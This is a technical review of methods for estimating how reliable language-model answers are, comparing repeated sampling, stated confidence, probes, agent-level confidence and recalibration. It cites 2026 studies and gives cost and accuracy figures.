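Sampling one answer to each of six wordings of a question did as well as sampling twelve answers to one wording. Unlike changing the temperature, paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. On Natural Questions, however, the gain was small and the ranking remained poor.

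Cox and colleagues got better results on both sets by representing each answer as a vector instead of sorting answers into groups. Answers with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and the measure is the total variance of the vectors. With six wordings, its AUROC was 0.849 on trivia and 0.696 on Natural Questions.

Paraphrasing mainly helped the model that had gone through preference training. On trivia, spreading twelve samples over six wordings raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 0.792 to 0.836, but raised the base version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. This fits the evidence that preference training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If the probability of a model's answer to one wording is artificially high, another wording may produce a different answer.

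Having a model write the paraphrases takes an extra call. A bigger problem is that a paraphrase may change the question. If a paraphrase of a question about taking a drug during pregnancy leaves out the pregnancy, the model may give a different answer because it was asked a different question. In high-stakes use, it would be safer to write the paraphrases for standard questions in advance and have an expert check them.

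### What ten samples cost

Generating the output takes most of the computing time for a reply, because a model can process its input all at once but has to produce its output one token at a time. If an answer takes *a* tokens and a statement of confidence takes *s* more, ten samples require 10*a* output tokens, and one answer with stated confidence requires *a* + *s*. For very short answers, *s* can be larger than *a*, and the two methods take about the same computing time. For long answers, *s* is small compared with *a*, and sampling takes about ten times as long.

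In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that accept both images and text on questions about radiology images. They counted output tokens separately for closed questions, such as those answered yes or no, and for open questions. Multiplying their average counts per answer by twenty gives the totals for twenty samples.

| Method | Closed questions | Open questions |
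|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers | 29 | 72 |
| Twenty short answers | 58 | 144 |
| One answer with stated confidence | 26 | 40 |
| One reply with several guesses | 92 | 92 |
| Stated confidence in two calls | 163 | 168 |
| One chain of thought with stated confidence | 138 | 141 |
| Ten chains of thought | 1,462 | 1,445 |

On closed questions an answer took about three tokens, so ten samples needed hardly more output than one reply with a stated confidence. In Byun and colleagues' tests, twenty samples used fewer tokens than one prompt for several guesses on closed questions (58 against 92), but more on open questions (144 against 92). Their remark that even twenty samples use less is therefore true only of the closed questions. With a chain of thought, ten samples used more than ten times as many tokens as one reply with a stated confidence.

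The difference in tokens is much larger for a reasoning model. If the model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, one reply with a stated confidence uses a little over 8,000 tokens, and ten samples use 80,000. At $8 per million output tokens, the price Mouzouni lists for GPT-4.1, the single reply costs about 6 cents and the ten samples cost 64 cents.

If a human review costs $50, as in the earlier example, nine extra samples costing 58 cents in total pay for themselves when they spare the reviewer a little over 1% of cases without letting more errors through. They would not be worth buying for a service that answers millions of routine questions, where a check might cost a few cents. Sampling is therefore easier to justify when the stakes are high, because the alternative is usually an expensive human review.

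Paying for extra samples also makes the answer slightly more accurate. When Mouzouni took GPT-4.1's most common answer to each school maths problem, the error rate was 6.4% with one sample and 4.6% with either ten or twenty. On MMLU exam questions, it was 21.2% with one sample, 20.4% with ten and 20.0% with twenty. These differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

Repeated sampling also adds to the cost of input, because the model has to process the question and any attachments for each sample. Suppose a user attaches a patient record of 20,000 tokens and wants a three-token answer. At GPT-4.1's price of $2 per million input tokens, processing the record costs 4 cents once and 40 cents ten times, while the output of all ten samples costs about a fiftieth of a cent. The near-tie between 29 and 26 tokens is therefore a poor guide to the cost of long inputs. Software that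 stores the processed input and reuses it for all ten samples avoids most of the repetition. If the samples use paraphrases of the question, the software can reuse the processed record only if the record comes before the question, because any text after the first changed word has to be processed again.

Sampling free-text answers also requires comparing them, which adds computation. Kuhn and colleagues used a comparison model with 1.5 billion parameters, which handled a pair in less time than their main model took to write one token. A user who sends the same checks to a large commercial model pays more. If each check contains 150 tokens of question, answers and instructions, 90 checks use 13,500 input tokens, compared with at most 6,600 with the shortcut. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of samples, from 45 for ten samples to 190 for twenty. Answers that are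 option letters, numbers or programs that can be run against tests don't need a comparison model.

Measuring uncertainty takes even more computation for long answers, because they contain many claims and two samples may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The 21 biographies yielded 150 claims, about seven each, so even one question per claim would mean 21 extra answers per biography, plus the calls that find the claims and write the questions. The method gives each claim its own score, so a reader can see which ones to check.

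Sampling need not take much longer than asking once, because the samples can run in parallel, but the user has to wait for the slowest. Suppose a reasoning model's reply is equally likely to be any length from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. The average is 8,000, but the longest of ten replies averages about 11,300, which makes the wait about 40% longer. In the medical image study, the chains of thought varied even more relative to their average length, with a mean of 146 tokens and a standard deviation of 367 on closed questions. The comparisons can start only as the replies arrive. A hospital that runs its own model also needs enough hardware to generate ten replies at once.

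### Taking fewer samples

Drawing three or five samples instead of ten takes less computation but makes it more likely that the samples will all agree by chance. If a model is split evenly between two answers, three samples all match 25% of the time, five match 6% and ten match 0.2%. Byun and colleagues concluded that a reliable estimate needs at least ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues also chose ten, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty were often enough.

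Another idea is to stop once the leading answer is clear. Mouzouni worked out what this takes if the user wants a guarantee. After k samples, let Δ be the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The rule stops when

Δ > 3 √( ln(2k(k + 1)/δ) / (2k) )

Here δ is the accepted risk of settling on an answer that would not have stayed in the lead. The gap can't exceed 1, and with δ at 5% the right-hand side first drops below 1 at k = 53. So even if every reply is the same, the rule can't stop before the 53rd. It needs this many replies because its guarantee has to hold for any number of possible answers and whenever the user checks the results. The guarantee covers only which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may still be wrong.

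A looser rule, without the guarantee, can stop after nine matching samples. When Mouzouni tested it on GPT-4.1 with four sets of questions, it used between 9.9 and 10.5 samples on average. That is about half as many as drawing twenty every time, but about the same as drawing ten.

A user who only needs a decision can often draw fewer samples. If the policy is to act when ten samples all agree and send everything else to review, sampling can stop at the first disagreement, because no later reply can change the decision. This takes about three samples on average when the model is split evenly between two answers, but it saves nothing on questions where the model is consistent, which may be most of them. The samples also have to run one after another, which is slow for a reasoning model. A compromise is to run three at once and draw the other seven only if those three agree. When the model is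 evenly split, the first three samples will disagree 75% of the time.

One can also sample only while testing a system. Mouzouni puts the cost of ten GPT-4.1 samples for each of about 3,200 test questions at no more than $84, and treats it as a one-time cost. This gives one figure for each kind of task, such as 94.6% for school maths and 83.4% for exam questions. Like scorer A's 70% in the ten-answer example, the figure can't show which answers to check, though it can help a user choose a model. It also describes the most common of ten answers, so someone who plans to use single answers would have to test those instead.

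### Predicting the spread from one pass

A model's internal features can indicate how much its answers would vary. A probe, the kind of small network that Kapoor and colleagues trained to predict correctness, can instead be trained to predict semantic entropy from these features. Training requires sampling many answers to many questions, but no one has to grade the answers. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy from the features present after the model has processed the question and before it starts to answer.

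Phillips and colleagues compared this with sampling and with their own method, distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the results of a procedure that takes more computation. Their student learns the whole distribution of the sampled answers, represented as vectors, instead of predicting a single score, and uses that distribution to compute how spread out the answers are. The table gives average AUROCs for seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

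| Method | Trivia | Exam questions, free-text answers | Work for each question in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 answers and comparisons |
| Probe predicting semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 | One pass |
| Probe trained on graded answers | 0.771 | 0.679 | One pass |
| Spread of answer vectors | 0.699 | 0.647 | 32 answers |
| Student trained on answer vectors | 0.708 | 0.623 | One pass |

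The probe that predicts semantic entropy avoids drawing 32 samples, but its AUROC was about 0.04 lower than with sampling. The student did as well as its teacher, the spread of the answer vectors, on trivia and nearly as well on exam questions, but on trivia both were much weaker than semantic entropy. However, the student can score any proposed answer, so it can flag one that doesn't fit the question.

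The probe trained on graded answers performed best of the one-pass methods and beat sampling on the exam questions. So a user who already has several thousand graded answers and access to the model's internals has little reason to train a probe on entropy instead.

To train a probe, Phillips and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of 4,000 questions, or 128,000 answers. Someone who instead drew nine extra samples per question would reach that total after about 14,000 questions, so a probe suits a busy service better than a small clinic. Each new version of the model needs a new probe because its internal features are different. Most companies don't let users see those features, so users can't use probes on the leading closed models.

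The more serious drawback of a probe for high-stakes use is that it is less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar predictor on graded answers and found that it performed worse when tested on a different set of questions. Sampling avoids this mismatch between training and test questions because it doesn't require training a predictor. A probe that takes only the question as input also can't assess the reply that the model then writes.

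### Reusing work the model already does

Some systems write many candidate answers in parallel to improve accuracy. Particle decoding, for example, extends perhaps 32 candidates token by token and gives each a weight. At intervals it copies high-weight candidates and drops low-weight ones. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) show that the numbers computed during this process can also be used to estimate how widely the model's probability is spread over whole answers, without generating any more answers.

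The new measure was tested on two sets of maths problems with four open models. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the best version had AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.884, compared with 0.801 to 0.862 for the probability of the returned answer. On easier school problems, the new measure's AUROCs were lower, at 0.658 to 0.782.

Counting how many of the candidates agreed was much less useful on the competition problems, with AUROCs of 0.547 to 0.696. Many candidates begin as copies of the same ancestor, so they tend to share its mistakes. These parallel candidates can't replace independent samples for measuring agreement.

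Part of the signal on competition problems comes from the length of the reply. Models write more on problems that are hard for them, and the number of tokens, which takes almost no computation to count, gave AUROCs of 0.678 to 0.852 by itself. On the school problems, though, length was nearly useless, at 0.479 to 0.626, so anyone using it has to check it on their own questions. The entropy measure kept its advantage among replies of similar length.

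The measure takes no extra computation if this kind of decoding is already in use, but starting 32 candidates just to obtain it would take about as much computation as drawing 32 samples. It also requires control over how the model generates text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested it only on maths, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

They also used the measure to decide where more computation was worthwhile. The system first ran every problem with eight candidates, then reran the most uncertain problems with 64. In three runs on competition problems, this matched the accuracy of giving every problem 64 candidates, while using 22.5 to 47.5% fewer candidates (34.2% on average). Those figures use the best cut-off for each run, chosen after seeing the results. With a single cut-off for all three runs, the reduction was 27.5%, which is closer to what a user who has to choose in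 advance could expect.

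## Stated confidence and sampling compared on the same questions

When answers are long, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one reply with a stated confidence. To test whether the extra compute is justified, researchers apply both methods to the same questions and compare how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons published in 2026, the model's stated confidence usually did this better than agreement among a few samples. Combining the two often worked better than either alone, though not for every model.

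### Up to eight samples on 17 tasks

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, from March 2026, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on about 13,600 questions, most of them multiple-choice. Three of the 17 tasks were in mathematics and eight in other sciences, engineering, health and economics (STEM). The other six, which the researchers call humanities, include law, business and psychology.

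Each model answered every question ten times, with a new chain of thought and a new stated confidence each time. To estimate what K samples would give, the researchers repeatedly drew K of the ten at random and averaged the results. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and broke ties at random. For stated confidence, they averaged the confidences attached to that answer. The hybrid score combines this average with agreement:

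hybrid = λ × agreement + (1 − λ) × mean stated confidence

They set λ to 0.5, which makes the hybrid a plain average. The table shows the average AUROC over models and tasks.

| Score | K | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
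| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Outside mathematics, agreement across eight samples ranked answers only 0.02 to 0.03 better than a single stated confidence and required eight times the output. Averaging the confidences stated in those eight samples worked better than measuring their agreement. The hybrid score did better still with two samples, and six more improved it by only about 0.02 outside mathematics.

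The second sample improves the confidence score but not accuracy. When two samples differ, the choice between them is random, so accuracy in mathematics was 89.6% with either one or two samples. It rose to 91.9% with eight.

Some tasks were exceptions to the averages. On law questions, agreement over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence over the same samples and 0.654 for the two-sample hybrid. Agreement over eight samples also beat stated confidence on the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817) and, by less than 0.01, on physics and engineering. The two-sample hybrid beat both agreement and stated confidence over eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks, all except law, AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

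AIME also distorts the mathematics column. It has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average, as much as each of the other two sets, which have more than 1,300 questions each. With one sample, gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of the AIME problems right, so its AUROC for stated confidence, 0.576 ± 0.211, depends on two or three errors. Without AIME, the mathematics average is 0.737 for one stated confidence and 0.742 for agreement over eight samples. The two-sample hybrid scores 0.816, about the same as stated confidence averaged over eight samples (0.812). Excluding AIME reduces the gain from a second sample from 0.129 to 0.079, not much more than the 0.064 in STEM and humanities.

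Improving the prompt helped less than adding a second sample. Del and colleagues tried six ways of asking for confidence, three of which used another call to read the whole chain of thought and rate the answer. The best of the six used this extra call and reached 0.738 in mathematics. It took more compute than asking once but ranked answers much less well than the hybrid with two samples.

### Why a second sample helps

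Suppose a model answers four questions twice each and gets two of them right.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Two samples | Agreement | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | Match | 1 | 0.95 |
| Right | 80% | Match | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 60% | Match | 1 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 90% | Differ | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence is 90% for one of the two wrong answers, so its AUROC is only 0.625. Agreement between samples is low for that answer but high for the other wrong one, where both samples made the same mistake, so its AUROC is 0.75. The hybrid, which averages the two signals, ranks both right answers above both wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1, because each wrong answer scores low on one of the signals. Averaging would not help if both signals failed on the same answer.

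Del and colleagues measured how similarly the two signals ranked the questions. The correlation was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where the hybrid also gained most. Part of the low correlation at K = 2 is probably noise, since two samples can match or differ by chance. A noisy signal can still add information if its errors differ from those of the other signal.

With two samples, agreement alone only sorts the questions into two groups, and stated confidence ranks the questions within each group. In the hybrid, a question whose samples match ranks above one whose samples differ unless its stated confidence is more than 50 points lower. Stated confidences tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so a much smaller weight on agreement would often produce a similar order. This may be why changing λ made almost no difference except at 0 and 1, where the hybrid uses only one signal.

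The value of agreement also depends on how long the model reasons. When Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with equal token budgets, agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort. During a long chain of thought, the model may try and reject some alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples.

### A better ranking may still be badly calibrated

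All these results are AUROCs, which don't measure calibration. When two samples match, the hybrid formula moves the stated confidence halfway to 1, so 80% becomes 0.90. This makes an overconfident model's overconfidence worse. When the samples differ, the score can't exceed 0.75, so a user with a threshold of 0.90 would send all such answers to review.

Averaging stated confidence over several samples doesn't ensure calibration either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for this average, usually taken over four samples per question. Before any extra training for calibration, the average had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.176 on familiar kinds of question and 0.305 on unfamiliar ones.

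### Two newer models on trivia questions

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues measured the calibration of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, one of which they later dropped. Each model gave an answer with a confidence, rated that answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the three new answers that matched the original. They also took the average of agreement and the confidence stated with the original answer.

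| Model and score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash, second-call rating | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek Flash, average | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, second-call rating | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
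| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, average | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.069 |

For both models, stated confidence ranked answers far better than agreement did. Claude's agreement had a worse Brier score than 0.074, the score from using Claude's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

Much of the calibration error in Claude's agreement came from right answers that too few samples matched. Two of its eight wrong answers had full agreement and the other six had at most two thirds, so overconfidence can explain no more than 6/99, or 0.061, of the ECE of 0.144. Some of the mismatches on right answers may have been differences in wording, because the researchers compared samples with the same text-matching rule that had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Grouping the answers by meaning might have reduced the error.

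Averaging the two signals slightly improved DeepSeek's results on most measures and made most of Claude's worse. All the 95% intervals for these changes included zero. For AUROC, the interval ran from −0.029 to +0.086 for DeepSeek and from −0.089 to +0.063 for Claude, so either a useful gain or a loss remains possible.

Stated confidence already had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, which left little room for improvement. Averaging it equally with agreement among three samples can also give the samples too much influence. A right answer with 95% stated confidence and one mismatched sample scores (0.95 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.81, while a wrong answer with 80% stated confidence and full agreement scores 0.90.

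Meyer and colleagues found that rewording moved 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The two models made only nine and eight errors, so rewording could change about as many decisions as there were errors to catch. One paraphrase also raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927.

Errors in the answer key also affected the results. Under the original key, 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Claude's counted as wrong. The researchers checked each one by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who had won eight. They also removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries. After these changes, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude, and both models looked much better calibrated.

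About a third of the answers marked wrong were therefore not clear errors, and marking a confident correct answer wrong makes the model look overconfident. But the researchers rechecked only the answers marked wrong. Any wrong answers that the key accepted still count as correct, so the corrected accuracy may be slightly too high.

### Errors that all samples share

DeepSeek repeated the original mistake in all three new samples for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. One of these six errors was a false claim about the origin of the ambulance. A user who acted on every answer where all the samples agreed would have acted on all six.

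*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. The share of errors that sampling can't detect therefore grew as the models improved. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature might have made some of the self-consistent errors vary.

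They then tested how well different scores separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Score | Science, varying errors | Science, self-consistent errors | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.684 |

As expected, semantic entropy did no better than chance on self-consistent errors. P(True) also did worse on these errors but was still somewhat able to detect them. Asking the model about its answer can therefore provide information that more samples would not.

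On hard questions, answers that a model gives consistently across samples can still be wrong very often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement as a measure of confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 for this model. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and got slightly more of the questions right.

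On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. These errors were therefore not due to chance in sampling. A minority of the questions may have a faulty answer key, as in the trivia test.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer text under every order only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1 56% of the time. Both models avoided option D, regardless of where the right answer was. A user can expose this false agreement by shuffling the options between samples, much as paraphrasing a question exposes answers that depend on its wording.

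A second model can catch some of the errors that a first model repeats across samples, but the evidence conflicts on how many. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding paired GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50 to 71% of the time, compared with 27 to 38% expected by chance.

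The two figures measure different things because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Ding counted only those that both models got wrong. Two wrong answers are also more likely to match when a question has just three wrong options. Ding's figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair of models. Asking a second model seems worthwhile for open-ended facts, but agreement between two models on a hard multiple-choice question is not independent confirmation of the answer.

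### When one run has many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, so it can state its confidence at many points. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents stated at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the current step number. The tests included HotpotQA, where questions require combining several documents, with a limit of six steps, and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, with a limit of 50.

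| Agent model and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The baseline had an advantage in calibration because the researchers fitted it on graded runs. But on the household tasks it also ranked runs much better than stated confidence did. Successful runs tend to end early, while failing ones continue towards the limit, so the step number helps predict whether a run will succeed. The Llama model was more confident on average in failed runs than in successful ones.

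Overconfidence grew late in the run in every test. For Qwen3.5-9B on the household tasks, stated confidence was 12 percentage points below the success rate during the first ten steps and 42 points above it during the last ten. A single ECE over all the steps does not show this change. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but had twice the ECE, at 0.248.

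Many runs went wrong early, while the agent was still confident. In the household runs that contained a mistake, Qwen3.5-9B made the first one about a third of the way through, on average, and stated 86% confidence in that action. Only 10% of these runs succeeded. The agent often returned to where it had been before the mistake, but used too many steps doing so.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, repeated whole runs to measure agreement, which Lin, Lan and colleagues did not do. They tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, three of which simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran each task once, asked the model to rate the result, and then ran it three more times. The table gives the average AUROC, using the best score of each type for each model and task set.

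| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own run | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three runs and three calls | 0.686 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and text comparisons | 0.603 |

The final message was a poor basis for comparison because it gives only the agent's own account of what it did. Comparing actions did slightly better than self-rating, by 0.014, but the researchers chose the best of four action scores and the best of two self-ratings after seeing the results. Having more scores to choose from favours the action comparison, so the difference is no evidence that the extra runs helped on average.

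Individual cases differed much more. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, agreement between outcomes scored 0.868, while the model's two self-ratings scored 0.356 and 0.430. For GPT-4o mini on telecoms tasks, agreement between outcomes scored 0.342, while the better self-rating scored 0.852. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of those tasks, so comparing outcomes mostly meant comparing one failure with another. These figures are rough because both task sets had few examples of the rarer outcome.

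Repeating an agent's run can also repeat its real-world effects. An agent that issues refunds, for example, can't process the same refund four times to see whether its actions agree, unless a test copy of the system is available. Sampling several judgements of one finished run avoids this problem. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach on runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, with Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge. On three sets of software and office tasks, asking the judge once for its confidence gave ECEs of 0.18 to 0.49 and AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66. Using the share of "true" verdicts among ten judgements gave ECEs of 0.24 to 0.45 and AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62, so the extra calls brought no clear benefit.

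King and colleagues got much lower ECEs, from 0.09 to 0.13, by splitting "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, having the judge rate each one separately, and multiplying the ratings. The AUROCs stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, so this method mostly corrected the scale of the confidence and did little to identify failed runs. On the software tasks, a score computed from another model's token probabilities behaved much like scorer A in the ten-answer example. Its ECE was only 0.10 because its values clustered near the overall success rate, but its AUROC was 0.47, so it was even worse at identifying failed runs.

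### Why the comparisons disagree

The individual results from Del and colleagues on the school maths problems and in physics, both with eight samples, suggest that stronger models leave less for agreement between samples to detect.

| Model | School maths: accuracy | School maths: agreement AUROC | School maths: stated AUROC | Physics: accuracy | Physics: agreement AUROC | Physics: stated AUROC |
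|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 93.8% | 0.767 | 0.780 | 86.5% | 0.794 | 0.782 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.759 | 0.769 | 84.0% | 0.835 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.7% | 0.597 | 0.777 | 90.2% | 0.751 | 0.778 |

On both tasks, agreement among sampled answers ranked the answers worse for more accurate models, while the ranking by stated confidence changed little. This fits the finding that as models improve, they lose errors that vary between samples before errors that they repeat. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and gpt-oss-20b ran at a higher temperature than the other two.

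How well agreement works depends on the type of question, because it can reveal only errors that vary between samples. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and two separate calculation errors rarely lead to the same one, so agreement over eight samples worked well there. A misremembered fact tends to recur in every sample, which helps explain why agreement did so poorly on trivia. In law, the three reasoning models got only about half the questions right, and their stated confidence was so close to useless that agreement did better with an AUROC of just 0.668.

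Studies can also reach opposite conclusions from the same answers by using different measures. On DeepSeek Flash's trivia answers, agreement had about half the ECE of the second-call rating (0.064 against 0.133) but was much worse at ranking the answers (0.765 against 0.920). Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also found that sampling was better calibrated but stated confidence ranked answers better.

A low ECE can be a coincidence. Ding compared several scores on 50 GPQA questions, and the lowest ECE, 0.13, came from averaging each answer's rank under the different signals. If ranks run from 0 to 1, their average is close to 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of these questions right. If a model got 90% of the questions right, the same method would look badly underconfident.

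Finally, a comparison can show less when a model makes few errors. DeepSeek made nine errors on trivia, and each accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. That is several times the 0.017 difference between DeepSeek's stated confidence and the average of that confidence and agreement. The more accurate a model is, the more questions a test needs to produce enough errors, and the more each mistake in the answer key distorts the result.

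## Correcting either signal with graded answers

Graded answers show how often a given confidence score has been right in the past. If a model stated 95% confidence on 200 questions and got 150 of them right, a user can read its next 95% as 75%. Agreement among samples can be corrected the same way. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a hard science question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time, so a user with those grades would read such agreement as about a 52% chance of being right.

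This recalibration leaves the model and its answers unchanged. Graded answers can also be used for training the model to state better probabilities, or for attaching a statistical guarantee to sampled answers.

### Three ways to relabel a score

Two of the three common methods work on log-odds. A confidence c has log-odds logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The corrected confidence ĉ is

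- temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)
- Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)
- isotonic regression: ĉ = f(c), where f never decreases and makes Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)² as small as possible

As before, yᵢ is the mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Platt scaling uses the values of a and b that make the observed marks most probable.

Take a model that says 95% and is right 75% of the time. The log-odds of 95% are ln 19 = 2.944, and those of 75% are ln 3 = 1.099. One confidence level can't fix both a and b, so suppose the model sometimes says 80% and is right on half of those answers. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386 and those of 50% are 0, which gives two equations:

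2.944a + b = 1.099

1.386a + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.558a = 1.099, so a = 0.705 and b = −0.977. The correction turns 95% into 75% and 80% into 50%, as intended. It also turns 90% into 64% and 99% into 91%, although the user has no graded answers at either level. Those two figures depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which is a weak basis for a high-stakes decision.

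Real corrections can be just as large. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of decisions with a median confidence of 99.9%. The fitted values, a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, lower that confidence to 78%.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that the corrected probability never falls as the original confidence rises. Suppose a model gets six of ten answers right at 80% confidence, five of ten at 90%, and fifteen of twenty at 95%. Accuracy falls between 80% and 90%, so the method pools those two groups and gives both 11/20, or 55%. The 95% group gets 75%. The method can be unreliable when groups are small. If the model has said 99% only three times and was right each time, isotonic regression turns 99% into 100%.

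Temperature scaling became popular because it works well on image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), it cut one classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013. That classifier assigned a probability to each of 100 categories, so a high temperature could push its top probability down towards 1%. Temperature scaling can't move a single stated confidence across 50%, because that confidence covers only two outcomes, right and wrong.

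Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling on eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions (ARC) and TruthfulQA, and Shen used 200 graded answers from each set for fitting. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature reached the upper limit of the search. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed about equally well.

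### A confident error stays on top

When a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores. Suppose the model gave 95% to a wrong answer and 80% to a right one, and the correction lowers these to 75% and 50%. The wrong answer still ranks higher. AUROC depends only on how right and wrong answers rank against each other, so the correction can't change it.

Shen proves a more practical version of this. Any threshold on the corrected scale accepts exactly the same answers as some threshold on the original scale. Correction therefore can't let a user accept more answers at the same error rate, but it does show where the threshold should be. In one of Shen's cases, a model stated 90% confidence in its answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just below the 70.2% threshold, so the case went to a person, and the model's answer was wrong.

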